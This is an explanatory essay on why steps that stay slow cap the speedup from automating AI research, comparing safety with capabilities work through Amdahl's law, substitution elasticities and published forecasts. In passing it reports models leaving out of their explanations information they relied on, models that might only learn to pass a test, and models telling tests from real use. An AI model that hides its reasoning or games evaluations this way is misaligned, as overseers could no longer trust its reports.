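# How non-automatable steps limit the speedup of AI safety and capabilities research

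## The steps of AI research and what it means to speed them up

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do parts of AI development, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. The companies that build the most capable models now use those models for a large share of this work. But some steps don't speed up because they still have to wait for a person to decide something, an experiment to finish, or an earlier idea. These steps limit how much faster the whole process can go, as Amdahl's law describes for computer systems.

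The ceiling on speedup may differ across kinds of AI research. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals people intend for it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains that alignment concerns a system's aims, not its knowledge or its morals, so an aligned system may be too weak to do the job, and one that faithfully runs a scam for a criminal is aligned with the criminal. If safety research has more of the slow steps, automation could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people know about keeping them safe.

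### One project of each kind

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) counts both safety and capabilities research as AI research and development, and describes both with one list of stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. This section uses a slightly finer list to show more clearly where people are involved, and illustrates it with two example projects.

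In the safety project, a team has noticed that when a model explains an answer, it leaves out information it relied on, and the team wants to train the model to stop doing this. Anthropic found this fault in its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, Transformer reports. In the capabilities project, another team wants to train a model to the same score on a standard test with a third less computing power.

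| Step | Safety project: the omitted information | Capabilities project: cheaper training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Does this fault deserve attention before others? Could it be a sign of something worse? | Which part of training wastes the most computing power? |
| Designing the experiment | Build prompts for which the team knows what the model relied on; pick a change in training; hold some situations back for testing | Pick a change in the training method, the model sizes to try it on and the baseline |
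| Writing code | Generate the prompts, retrain the model, score its explanations | Implement the method, measure cost and score |
| Running it | Retrain, then question the model thousands of times | Train a series of small models, then larger ones |
| Interpreting results | Omissions fell sharply. On which prompts, and why those? | Small models got cheaper to train. Does the gain grow or shrink with size? |
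| Checking | Does the model now report what it relied on, or does it only produce explanations that pass this test? | Does the gain survive a rerun, new test questions and a full-size model? |
| Deciding what to do next | Adopt the fix, extend it or give it up | Use the method in the next big training run, refine it or give it up |

Both teams would repeat some of the steps in the table. When a check fails, the researchers go back to the design step, or sometimes to the question, and most projects do this several times.

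### Who does which step

AI systems have taken over writing code more completely than any other step. According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, while engineers directed and reviewed the work.

Running an experiment has gone much the same way when someone has fixed the goal in advance. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. This task is close to a small version of the capabilities project. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These multiples measure the speedup of the training code, not of research,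 and they depend on how inefficient the code was at the start. Large training runs also need monitoring and repair, and Chan and colleagues found little data on how well AI systems do this. In one anecdote from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days.

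AI systems now also design experiments and interpret results, mostly under supervision. In one safety research project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, closed 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. So the agents carried out the middle of the project but still depended on people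 for the steps at either end.

People still mostly do those end steps themselves: choosing which problems matter, judging which results to trust, and recognising dead ends. But models are getting better at the last of these. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude judge rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. This sample favoured the models because it included only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 others, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

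METR, an outside non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, later found much the same division of labour when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of what METR found.

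A human gate is a point where research waits for a person to decide, check or approve something. Both projects in the table have gates at the first and last steps, and usually at the checking step too. Gates can become more of an obstacle as the other steps get faster. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once models were producing so much code, and the company now also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

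### What "faster" can refer to

For a fixed piece of research, the speedup is a ratio of calendar times:

*S* = (time it took before automation) / (time it takes now)

If the omission project used to take twelve weeks and now takes four, *S* is 3. Both times must be for the same piece of research, so the weak-supervisor experiment doesn't give a value of *S*. Its agents used 800 hours, whereas two people in an ordinary working week would have used about 80, and the agents reached a different result.

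Published claims about acceleration often concern something other than *S*. Many report the time saved on one task, which can be large even when the researcher's total output hardly changes. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes, where each document or code change takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. If the engineer still divides the day evenly, they produce four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Assuming the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in the value of the work is between these two figures, depending on how far an extra code change makes up for a missing document.

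The gap between the figures widens when one task speeds up more. When code changes become five times faster, METR's example gives a speedup of 67% on the old mix of work and 200% on the new mix, with a gain in value of 124%. People also start doing things they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that gets done only because AI has made it quick. This is a reason to be careful with figures such as Anthropic's for a batch of more than 800 bug fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026. The supervising engineer thought the batch would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been well worth having, but no one would have spent four years making them by hand.

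AI raises a researcher's output by more than it raises the pace of research, because experiments also need computing power, which a faster researcher does not add. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimated the rise in output from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025. Assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else, he put the rise in effective output at around 2.5 times, or nearer 2 if AI-written code is much wordier than human code.

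Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* roughly estimates that if everyone at an AI company worked four times faster, AI research and development would go about 2.15 times faster. Overall AI progress would be only about 1.75 times faster, because roughly a third of it comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't enlarge. The author says the constants are guesses, and other plausible values would change the results considerably.

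Evidence from inside Anthropic shows the same pattern. The Indian Express reports that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, while staff who used its most capable internal model told METR they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews. The rate of improvement comes from benchmark scores at one company, so it measures capabilities and is only a rough guide to the field. There is less data on safety research. Chan and colleagues noted in March 2026 that it was unclear whether productivity gains differed between safety teams and other teams.

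### Ten times the staff or ten times the speed

AI's effect on total output can be measured as serial uplift or parallel uplift. Redwood Research defines both by imagining that a company gives up all its AI assistance in exchange for faster staff or more staff. Serial uplift is the *X* at which the company would accept having everybody work *X* times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Parallel uplift is the *X* at which it would accept having *X* times as many people, with the same spread of skills and knowledge as the current staff, all working at their speed without AI. Redwood's author holds that a given amount of parallel uplift is worth much less than the same amount of serial uplift.

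The omission project shows why making one researcher ten times faster saves more time than having ten researchers. Suppose one researcher needs twelve weeks, or sixty working days, to do it. The same researcher working ten times faster, with computers that also ran ten times faster, would finish in six days. Ten researchers at ordinary speed could divide up the prompts and try ten changes in training at once. But they still couldn't interpret a run before it ended, or design the second experiment until somebody understood why the first one failed. They would also have to brief each other and would sometimes duplicate work, and one person would have to make sense of all ten sets of results. They would certainly finish in less than twelve weeks, but hardly in six days.

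How much of the extra people's effort is wasted depends on the task. If the task is to try a long list of candidate methods against a fixed score, ten people can each take a tenth of the list and waste little effort. If each step depends on the result of the previous one, nine of the ten will spend most of their time waiting.

AI assistance provides some of each kind of uplift. A model writes code much faster than a person does, and a company can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, day and night. Extra copies are easier to add than extra speed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a world in which research can absorb only so much parallel effort at a given level of technology, so that copies beyond that limit add nothing. Neither faster models nor more copies make a person think faster at a step that requires a human.

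### Whether a lag in safety research would matter

Safety research plausibly has more steps that resist acceleration than capabilities research, because its results are harder to check. The team with the cheaper training method has a score and a computing bill, which are both hard to misread, although the gain may still vanish at full size. The team with the omission problem has a model that now passes its test, but a model that had only learned to recognise the test would pass too. This is a real possibility, since Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. The weak-supervisor experiment is evidence against this view, since it was safety research with a score and agents did most of it.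 Capabilities research also has long waits, above all for large training runs.

Much safety work has to be finished before capabilities research produces the models that need it. If automation speeds up safety research less than capabilities research, safeguards can arrive too late even though safety research is faster than before. Suppose a safeguard needs four years of research at the old speed, and the models that will need it are also four years away. Without automation, both are ready at the same time. If automation makes safety research twice as fast and capabilities research four times as fast, the safeguard is ready after two years and the models after one.

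If both projects sped up fourfold, both would finish after one year. Regulators, courts and employers would then have one year to prepare instead of four, and Chan and colleagues doubt that human and institutional responses would accelerate along with the technology. The deadline for the safeguard is somewhat flexible, because developers can hold a model back until the safeguard exists. Some safety research also cannot begin until there is a model to study, so faster capabilities research lets that work start sooner. How much the two speedups could differ depends first on how much of each project's time goes to the steps that stay slow.

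## How an unautomated step caps the speedup

Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, disagreed with the many computer designers in the 1960s who expected the next large gains to come from connecting processors to share a job. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions executed in production work were "housekeeping", the management of data. This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors wouldn't speed it up. He thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even with such reductions, the whole job would run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest.

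His paper contains no equations, but the argument behind what people now call Amdahl's law takes only a few lines of algebra, and it applies to research as well as to computers. Take a project that used to last one unit of time. The unautomated share, *f*, is the fraction of that time taken by steps that automation does not speed up. The other steps took 1 − *f*. If AI makes them *a* times faster, they now take (1 − *f*)/*a*, while the slow steps still take *f*. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

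*S* = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*a*)

As *a* grows, (1 − *f*)/*a* shrinks towards zero, and *S* approaches 1/*f* without reaching it. Amdahl's figures fit this limit. Halving the 40% housekeeping share leaves 20%, for a ceiling of 5, and cutting it to a third leaves about 13%, for a ceiling of 7.5.

The fraction *f* is a share of the schedule before automation, so it's easy to misjudge by looking at a team that already uses AI. Suppose *f* is 0.1 and the other steps now run ten times faster. The unautomated steps then take up 53% of the new schedule. Someone who surveyed the team then might estimate *f* at about a half and conclude that automation could at most double the team's original pace, when it has already made the team more than five times faster.

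### A gap that starts small

The values of *f* in this example are invented. Suppose the slow steps take 10% of the time in capabilities research and 30% in safety research, and AI speeds up everything else equally in both.

| Speed of the automated steps (*a*) | Capabilities speedup (*f* = 0.1) | Safety speedup (*f* = 0.3) | Capabilities ÷ safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
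| 10 times | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 3 |

When AI doubles the speed of the automated steps, the two fields move at nearly the same pace, and a survey might not detect the difference. When those steps run a hundred times faster, capabilities research moves almost three times as fast as safety research. So evidence that AI helps both fields about equally today would be little help in predicting whether it will continue to do so.

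Better tools for the automated steps can't close this gap. Once *a* exceeds 4.5 in capabilities research, that field moves faster than safety research could with infinitely fast tools. If the omission project from the first section takes sixty working days, the slow steps take eighteen of them. Raising *a* from 10 to 100 shortens the project from about 22 days to a little over 18, and raising it further would save less than a day.

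When the automated steps are already fast, automating some of the slow steps saves much more time than speeding up the automated ones further. With *a* at 10, halving the safety team's *f* to 0.15 gives a speedup of 4.3, compared with 3.3 from making the automated steps ten times faster again. With *a* at 2, however, doubling *a* gives a speedup of 2.1 and halving *f* gives only 1.7. Doubling *a* and halving *f* give the same speedup when *a* = 1/*f*. The safety team should therefore switch its attention to the slow steps once *a* passes 3.3, whereas the capabilities team can wait until *a* reaches 10.

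Under this formula, either field could be the slower one. If waiting for training runs took 30% of the time in capabilities research, and slow steps took only 10% in safety research, the two columns would swap. The formula treats *f* as constant, although AI systems keep taking over steps that used to need a person.

### New decisions as the slow step

In one account, some work resists automation because an AI system can't guess what the person wants. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) treats a task as a long list of small decisions. An AI agent can handle the routine ones from what it already knows, but a person has to specify the novel ones. In the omission project, the code for retraining the model is mostly routine, while deciding what should count as information the model "relied on" is probably novel.

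The novel fraction serves as *f* in Liang's model, so a task in which 30% of the decisions are novel can be sped up by at most a factor of 3.3. People also spend effort checking the agent's output, correcting it and dividing the work into pieces. Liang assumes that all this effort grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so a better agent reduces the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still needs twice the effort.

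Liang simulated this, assuming that specifying one novel decision takes one unit of human effort. When 30% of decisions were novel, an error-prone agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision overall. A more accurate agent that also caught 80% of its own errors needed 0.36. Specification accounted for 0.30 of that, so even a flawless agent could save at most 0.06 more. When 10% of decisions were novel, the error-prone agent needed 0.38, so cutting the novel share to a third helped about as much as using the far better agent. Liang says the simulations only show what follows from the assumptions and don't prove them.

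The weakest of those assumptions is that the share of novel decisions stays fixed. Liang defines novelty by what the agent can predict, so an agent that understands its users better faces fewer novel decisions in the same task. In another of the simulations, human effort falls from 1.05 units per decision, when the agent can infer nothing about what the user wants, to 0.06, when it can infer 99% of it. Effort still grows in proportion to task length, as Liang stresses, but the seventeenfold drop matters much more for the speedup. Liang also accepts that effort could stop growing in proportion to task length if the agent can learn during the task, and considers this the most likely way for the framework to fail.

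In the model, automatic checking is a clearer reason to expect a difference between safety and capabilities research. If a machine can check the output, an agent can retry until the output passes, and people have less to specify and inspect. With 30% of decisions novel, Liang's formula gives 0.37 units of human effort per decision when no automatic check exists and 0.08 when a machine can check everything. The constants are assumptions, so the exact ratio means little. But a machine can check the cheaper-training project more easily than the omission project, so under this model the two could need very different amounts of human time even if they contain equally many new ideas.

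Liang's other argument for lasting human involvement is that errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. To keep each unchecked stretch at least 80% reliable, a person has to check the work every 22 steps. Liang adds that each further "nine" of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% and so on, takes roughly equal engineering effort. That seems to weaken the argument, since at 99.9% a person needs to check only every 223 steps. If each round of similar effort removes nine-tenths of the remaining checks, human checking should quickly become less of a limit on the speedup.

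### When the human share shrinks

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, GovAI researcher Tadepalli (2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. AI progress speeds up this research in two ways. Better capability reduces the human-only share of tasks, and better efficiency lets each chip do more work on the tasks AI can already do. Tadepalli asks whether these two effects could keep progress accelerating without more chips or staff. How quickly the human-only share is shrinking overall is an empirical question.

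Efficiency alone isn't enough. If AI labour were unlimited, all the human researchers could move to the human-only tasks. If no other work can substitute for those tasks, the organisation could then do at most 1/*f* times the research its people could do alone, which is Amdahl's ceiling again. (Tadepalli's main estimates let other work partly substitute for them, which raises the ceiling.) Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour wouldn't grow.

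No one has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast *f* falls. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task up to some length and none that are longer. From this assumption and the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work, with a range of 30% to 73% depending on the values used for task lengths. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

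In the invented example, one doubling would cut *f* from 0.1 to 0.04 in capabilities research and from 0.3 to 0.12 in safety research. The ceilings would rise from 10 to 25 and from 3.3 to 8.3, respectively. If the human share shrinks at the same rate in both fields, the capabilities ceiling would stay three times as high, but the safety ceiling would reach any given level only about five months after the capabilities ceiling did, so safety research wouldn't be stuck at a low limit.

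That condition may well fail, because a task's length is a poor guide to whether it needs a person. A research lead might take two minutes to decide whether to trust a result. Under Tadepalli's assumption, AI would have automated such a short task long ago. In practice, the project still waits for the lead, no matter how long a task AI can complete. If safety research has more steps like this, its *f* will fall more slowly than we would expect from time horizons.

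For AI research as a whole, the model's results suggest that human-only tasks are usually not the tightest limit. Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The human-only share shrank fast enough to sustain acceleration in 85% of draws, efficiency grew fast enough in 56%, and both conditions held in 49%. The 49% is only a share of these draws, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. At the central estimates, each doubling of cumulative research effort shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the strict ceiling of 1/*f* by the same factor, more than the doubling needed to keep progress accelerating.

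Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws, but published estimates of its growth differ by a factor of ten. The model also omits the computing power that experiments need, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It can't describe fully automated research either, because the human-only share in the model never reaches zero.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

Some forecasters expect the share to reach zero. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. The estimates behind it come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), whose multipliers compare the pace of software progress with what people could achieve without AI on the same hardware. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* notes that the scenario's speedups cover the time spent running experiments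 as well as writing code. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to each multiplier.

| Milestone | Multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | *f* must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (15% chance of none) | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | 0.05% |

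Steve Newman objected to these numbers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). AI development includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities, and he argued that some of them will inevitably be harder to automate. In one of his examples, AI is superhuman at 190 of 200 activities but no better than people at the other ten. Each activity is at least 0.1% of the work, so those ten make up at least 1% and the speedup can't exceed 100. A speedup of 2,000 would be possible only if the work still done at human speed had taken no more than about a minute of a forty-hour week.

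Kokotajlo and Lifland accept a version of this for the first milestone. They suppose a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but estimate an overall speedup of only 5, because analysing results, planning and waiting for experiments would become bottlenecks. In the formula, this corresponds to an *f* of about 0.19. They estimated the overall speedup by guessing how a company would reorganise around fast coding. For example, it could give all its chips to its most urgent project for a while, since the code for the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished.

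The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Newman that the definitions of the later milestones leave no unautomated step. A superhuman AI researcher has to match or beat the best people at whatever task would otherwise slow the work, and it does tasks thirty times faster than they do. So even if AI is only as good as people at the ten hard-to-automate activities, and extra copies don't help with them, those activities take a thirtieth of the time and the ceiling on the speedup rises from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt compared this with pure mathematics, where he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster if a billion copies of each of the best 1,000 mathematicians ran at 1,000 times human speed.

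Newman answered that speed is little use when quality is too low, because many fast agents that choose experiments badly may still not choose a good one. But he conceded the point about definitions, and in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. He still questioned how long the milestones would take to reach, especially if AI improves slowly at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and whether a roughly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts could support such speedups.

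Greenblatt's argument from definitions is valid, but it places the slow steps earlier, before AI has mastered every part of research. Until then, people still do some of the work, and Amdahl's law applies in full. Every AI system that companies use for research today is at this stage. Greenblatt himself thought the forecast's multipliers were too high, but also that its estimates of the human-only years were somewhat too long. Kokotajlo and Lifland stress that their figures rely heavily on intuition, and they published a revised model in December 2025.

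An AI that thinks thirty times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that if every researcher at a company worked thirty times faster with the same chips, software progress would be only about 7 times faster. They based this partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at 60% of their usual speed. The forecasters lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies because they thought those researchers' work needed more computing power. The 40% figure is a guess based on six answers, but if it's right, shortages of computing power hold back capabilities research more than safety research, which is the reverse of the invented example.

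The definition also covers only what an AI system can do, and people may not let it do everything it can. A superhuman AI researcher might be able to judge whether the omission fix works, but a company that doubted the system's honesty would still want a person to check, and that step would run at human speed. Human checks like this seem more likely in safety research, where the trustworthiness of AI systems is often in question.

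Under Amdahl's law, slowing some steps of a project by a given factor can change its total time much more than speeding them up by the same factor. With *f* at 0.1, making the other steps 100 times slower makes a project take 90 times as long, while making them 100 times faster makes it only 9.2 times faster. A commenter on Newman's second post tried to make the large speedups more intuitive by imagining an AI company with few, mediocre researchers who think and write code 100 times slower than normal. The commenter argued that because this company would obviously fall far behind, one with researchers 100 times faster should pull far ahead. Given the asymmetry, the large slowdown is weak evidence for a large speedup.

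A better reply to the bottleneck argument, from *AI 2027*, is that AI might reduce the amount of slow work a project needs. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at 2. But if AI chooses much better experiments, the team needs fewer of them to learn the same amount, and progress could more than double. Newman doubted that this would carry over to the many other activities in AI development, and expected good judgement about experiments to arrive late. Amdahl's law can't settle the disagreement, because it assumes that the slow steps take as long as before. The answer depends on how far choosing better experiments reduces the number needed.

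## When other work can replace the slow step

Besides choosing better experiments, a team can reduce slow work by doing more of the work that AI has sped up. In the cheaper-training project, a researcher might once have spent a week working out which of ten changes was most likely to save computing power, because each change took days to code. If an AI system can code all ten in an afternoon, the team can skip most of the thinking and try them all in small, rough runs. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this substitution because it assumes a fixed mix of work.

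### How easily one kind of work makes up for another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function, which treats σ as the same whatever the mix of work. Let *x* be the amount of automated work a team gets done in a week and *z* the amount of slow work, each as a multiple of the amount before automation. With *f* as the unautomated share, the team's output is

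*Y* = [(1 − *f*) *x*^ρ + *f* *z*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Before automation *x*, *z* and *Y* all equal 1. Now suppose AI makes the automated steps *a* times faster, and the team divides its time so as to get the most output. The speedup becomes

*S* = [*f* + (1 − *f*) *a*^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here *S* compares the times needed to reach an equally good result, even if the team gets there by a different mix of steps.

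When σ is 0, the scarcer kind of work limits output, so extra code is useless without more of everything else, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, the case economists call Cobb-Douglas, *S* is *a*^(1−*f*). The team keeps dividing its time the same way, and the speedup has no ceiling. The 124% gain in value in METR's example from the first section fits this case, because half the engineer's time went on code changes that became five times faster, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24. When σ is above 1, the team moves most of its time to the automated work, and for large *a* the speedup grows almost in proportion to *a*.

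If σ is between 0 and 1, the speedup still has a ceiling, but it is higher than Amdahl's. It equals 1/*f* raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). The table shows the speedup when slow steps originally took 30% of the time.

| σ | Automated steps 2 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 11 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.6 | 5.0 | 25 | no ceiling |
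| 2 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 70 | no ceiling |

The value of σ has little effect on the total gain at a twofold speedup but a very large effect at a hundredfold speedup. Cunningham, an economist at METR, makes the general point in a draft, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026), that the total gain can be estimated without knowing σ only if the speedup is small or covers nearly all of someone's work. For example, a fivefold speedup on a tenth of the work raises output by 9% if σ is 0, by 17.5% if σ is 1 and by 40% if σ is 2.

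How people spend their time gives a clue to σ. When a task gets faster, σ is below 1 if people then spend a smaller share of their day on it, and above 1 if they spend a larger share. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day on literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours by hand. If reviews always took about 1% of his time, σ is 1, and the roughly hundredfold speedup raises his total output by only about 5%. His output doesn't double because he would never have spent whole days on literature reviews. He guesses that most use of language models goes on "Cadillac tasks" like this. He also warns against relying on a single value of σ when the speedup is large.

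### Weak links

Growth economists study the same question for the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model the economy as many tasks, all essential. A machine can replace a person within a task, but doing more of one task compensates poorly for doing too little of another. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links" and set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3.

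Jones and Tonetti give two arguments for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). First, several studies put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at between 0.3 and 0.7, and they show that σ should be lower still. Second, computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other work, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

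If machines became infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3 and would more than triple with σ at 0.75. The formula for *S* gives larger gains, nearly 80% at 0.3, because in the formula everyone freed by the machines moves to the slow tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti leave the amount of work on those tasks unchanged. Which estimate is closer for a research lab depends on whether people who used to write code can do the work that is now scarce.

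They attribute most past growth to automating more tasks, and little to improving the machines on tasks already automated. They estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. This estimate is shaky because they measured the spread of automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

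Their projections show growth speeding up slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth explodes shortly before 2060, but only if no essential task still needs a person. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

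Coey (2026) objects, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, that this model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks. Firms have a strong incentive to direct innovation at the tasks that hold them back. Coey adds that AI may also make people faster at a bottleneck task without replacing them. Both points seem right for AI companies, which can see where their own work is piling up. Anthropic's automated code reviewer, for example, targets one such bottleneck. But Coey doesn't estimate how much this would change the results, and an incentive to automate a task doesn't guarantee that anyone can do it.

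### What eight times as much code implies

The value of σ for a whole economy is weak evidence of its value inside a research lab. Kwa has made the most detailed attempt to learn about σ inside a lab, using the eightfold rise in merged code per contributor that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If σ is 1, total research output is then multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. He calls this researcher uplift and treats it as serial uplift. He then asks what would have to be true for researchers to produce eight times as much code at other values of σ.

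| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If σ is low, researchers soon have all the code they can use and shift their hours to the scarce work. Coding must then have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code in the few hours they still spend on it. If σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the extra code.

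Kwa shows that the effect of σ vanishes, to a first approximation, when code output has risen by *e*², or about 7.4 times, which happens to be close to the eightfold rise used here. By the same equations, a twentyfold rise would imply an uplift of 3.4 if σ is 0.5 and 6.0 if it is 2. So if code output keeps climbing, the estimate will depend more and more on σ. It already depends heavily on the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa set this share at a half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With an eightfold rise and σ at 1, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% would give 4.3.

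The table also rules out strict complements, the case where σ is 0. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work, by giving it the half of their time that coding used to take, so they could use only twice as much code, not eight times as much. Values just above 0 are possible but implausible. At 0.5, AI would have to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and at 0.3 more than 100 times, with researchers spending under 4% of their time on code. Kwa thinks the true speedup is below 23 times and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding, so he puts σ at 0.5 or higher. At 0.5, infinitely fast coding could raise a researcher's output fourfold, compared with twofold under Amdahl's law.

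All of this assumes that researchers write the extra code because the research benefits from it. Kwa gives several reasons why it might not.

AI systems may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial with open-source developers in early 2025, the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Correcting for the middle of that range would shrink the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold. Kwa applied this correction to a version of his model in which AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code, and the uplift fell from between 2.33 and 2.66 to between 1.84 and 2.08.

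Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. People may also divide their time badly, perhaps because coding with AI is fun. They can also misjudge how much AI helps. Developers in the METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although inexperience with the tools partly explains this.

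Kwa thinks only very large effects of this kind would bring the uplift below 2, and he estimates it at about 2.5. He then applies Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which raises researcher uplift to the power 0.55 to account for limited computing power. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 becomes a research speedup of 1.77. This would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

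Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling and conclusion. His colleague Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in code is closer to 2.5 times and "the argument falls apart". With σ at 1, the uplift would then be about 1.6.

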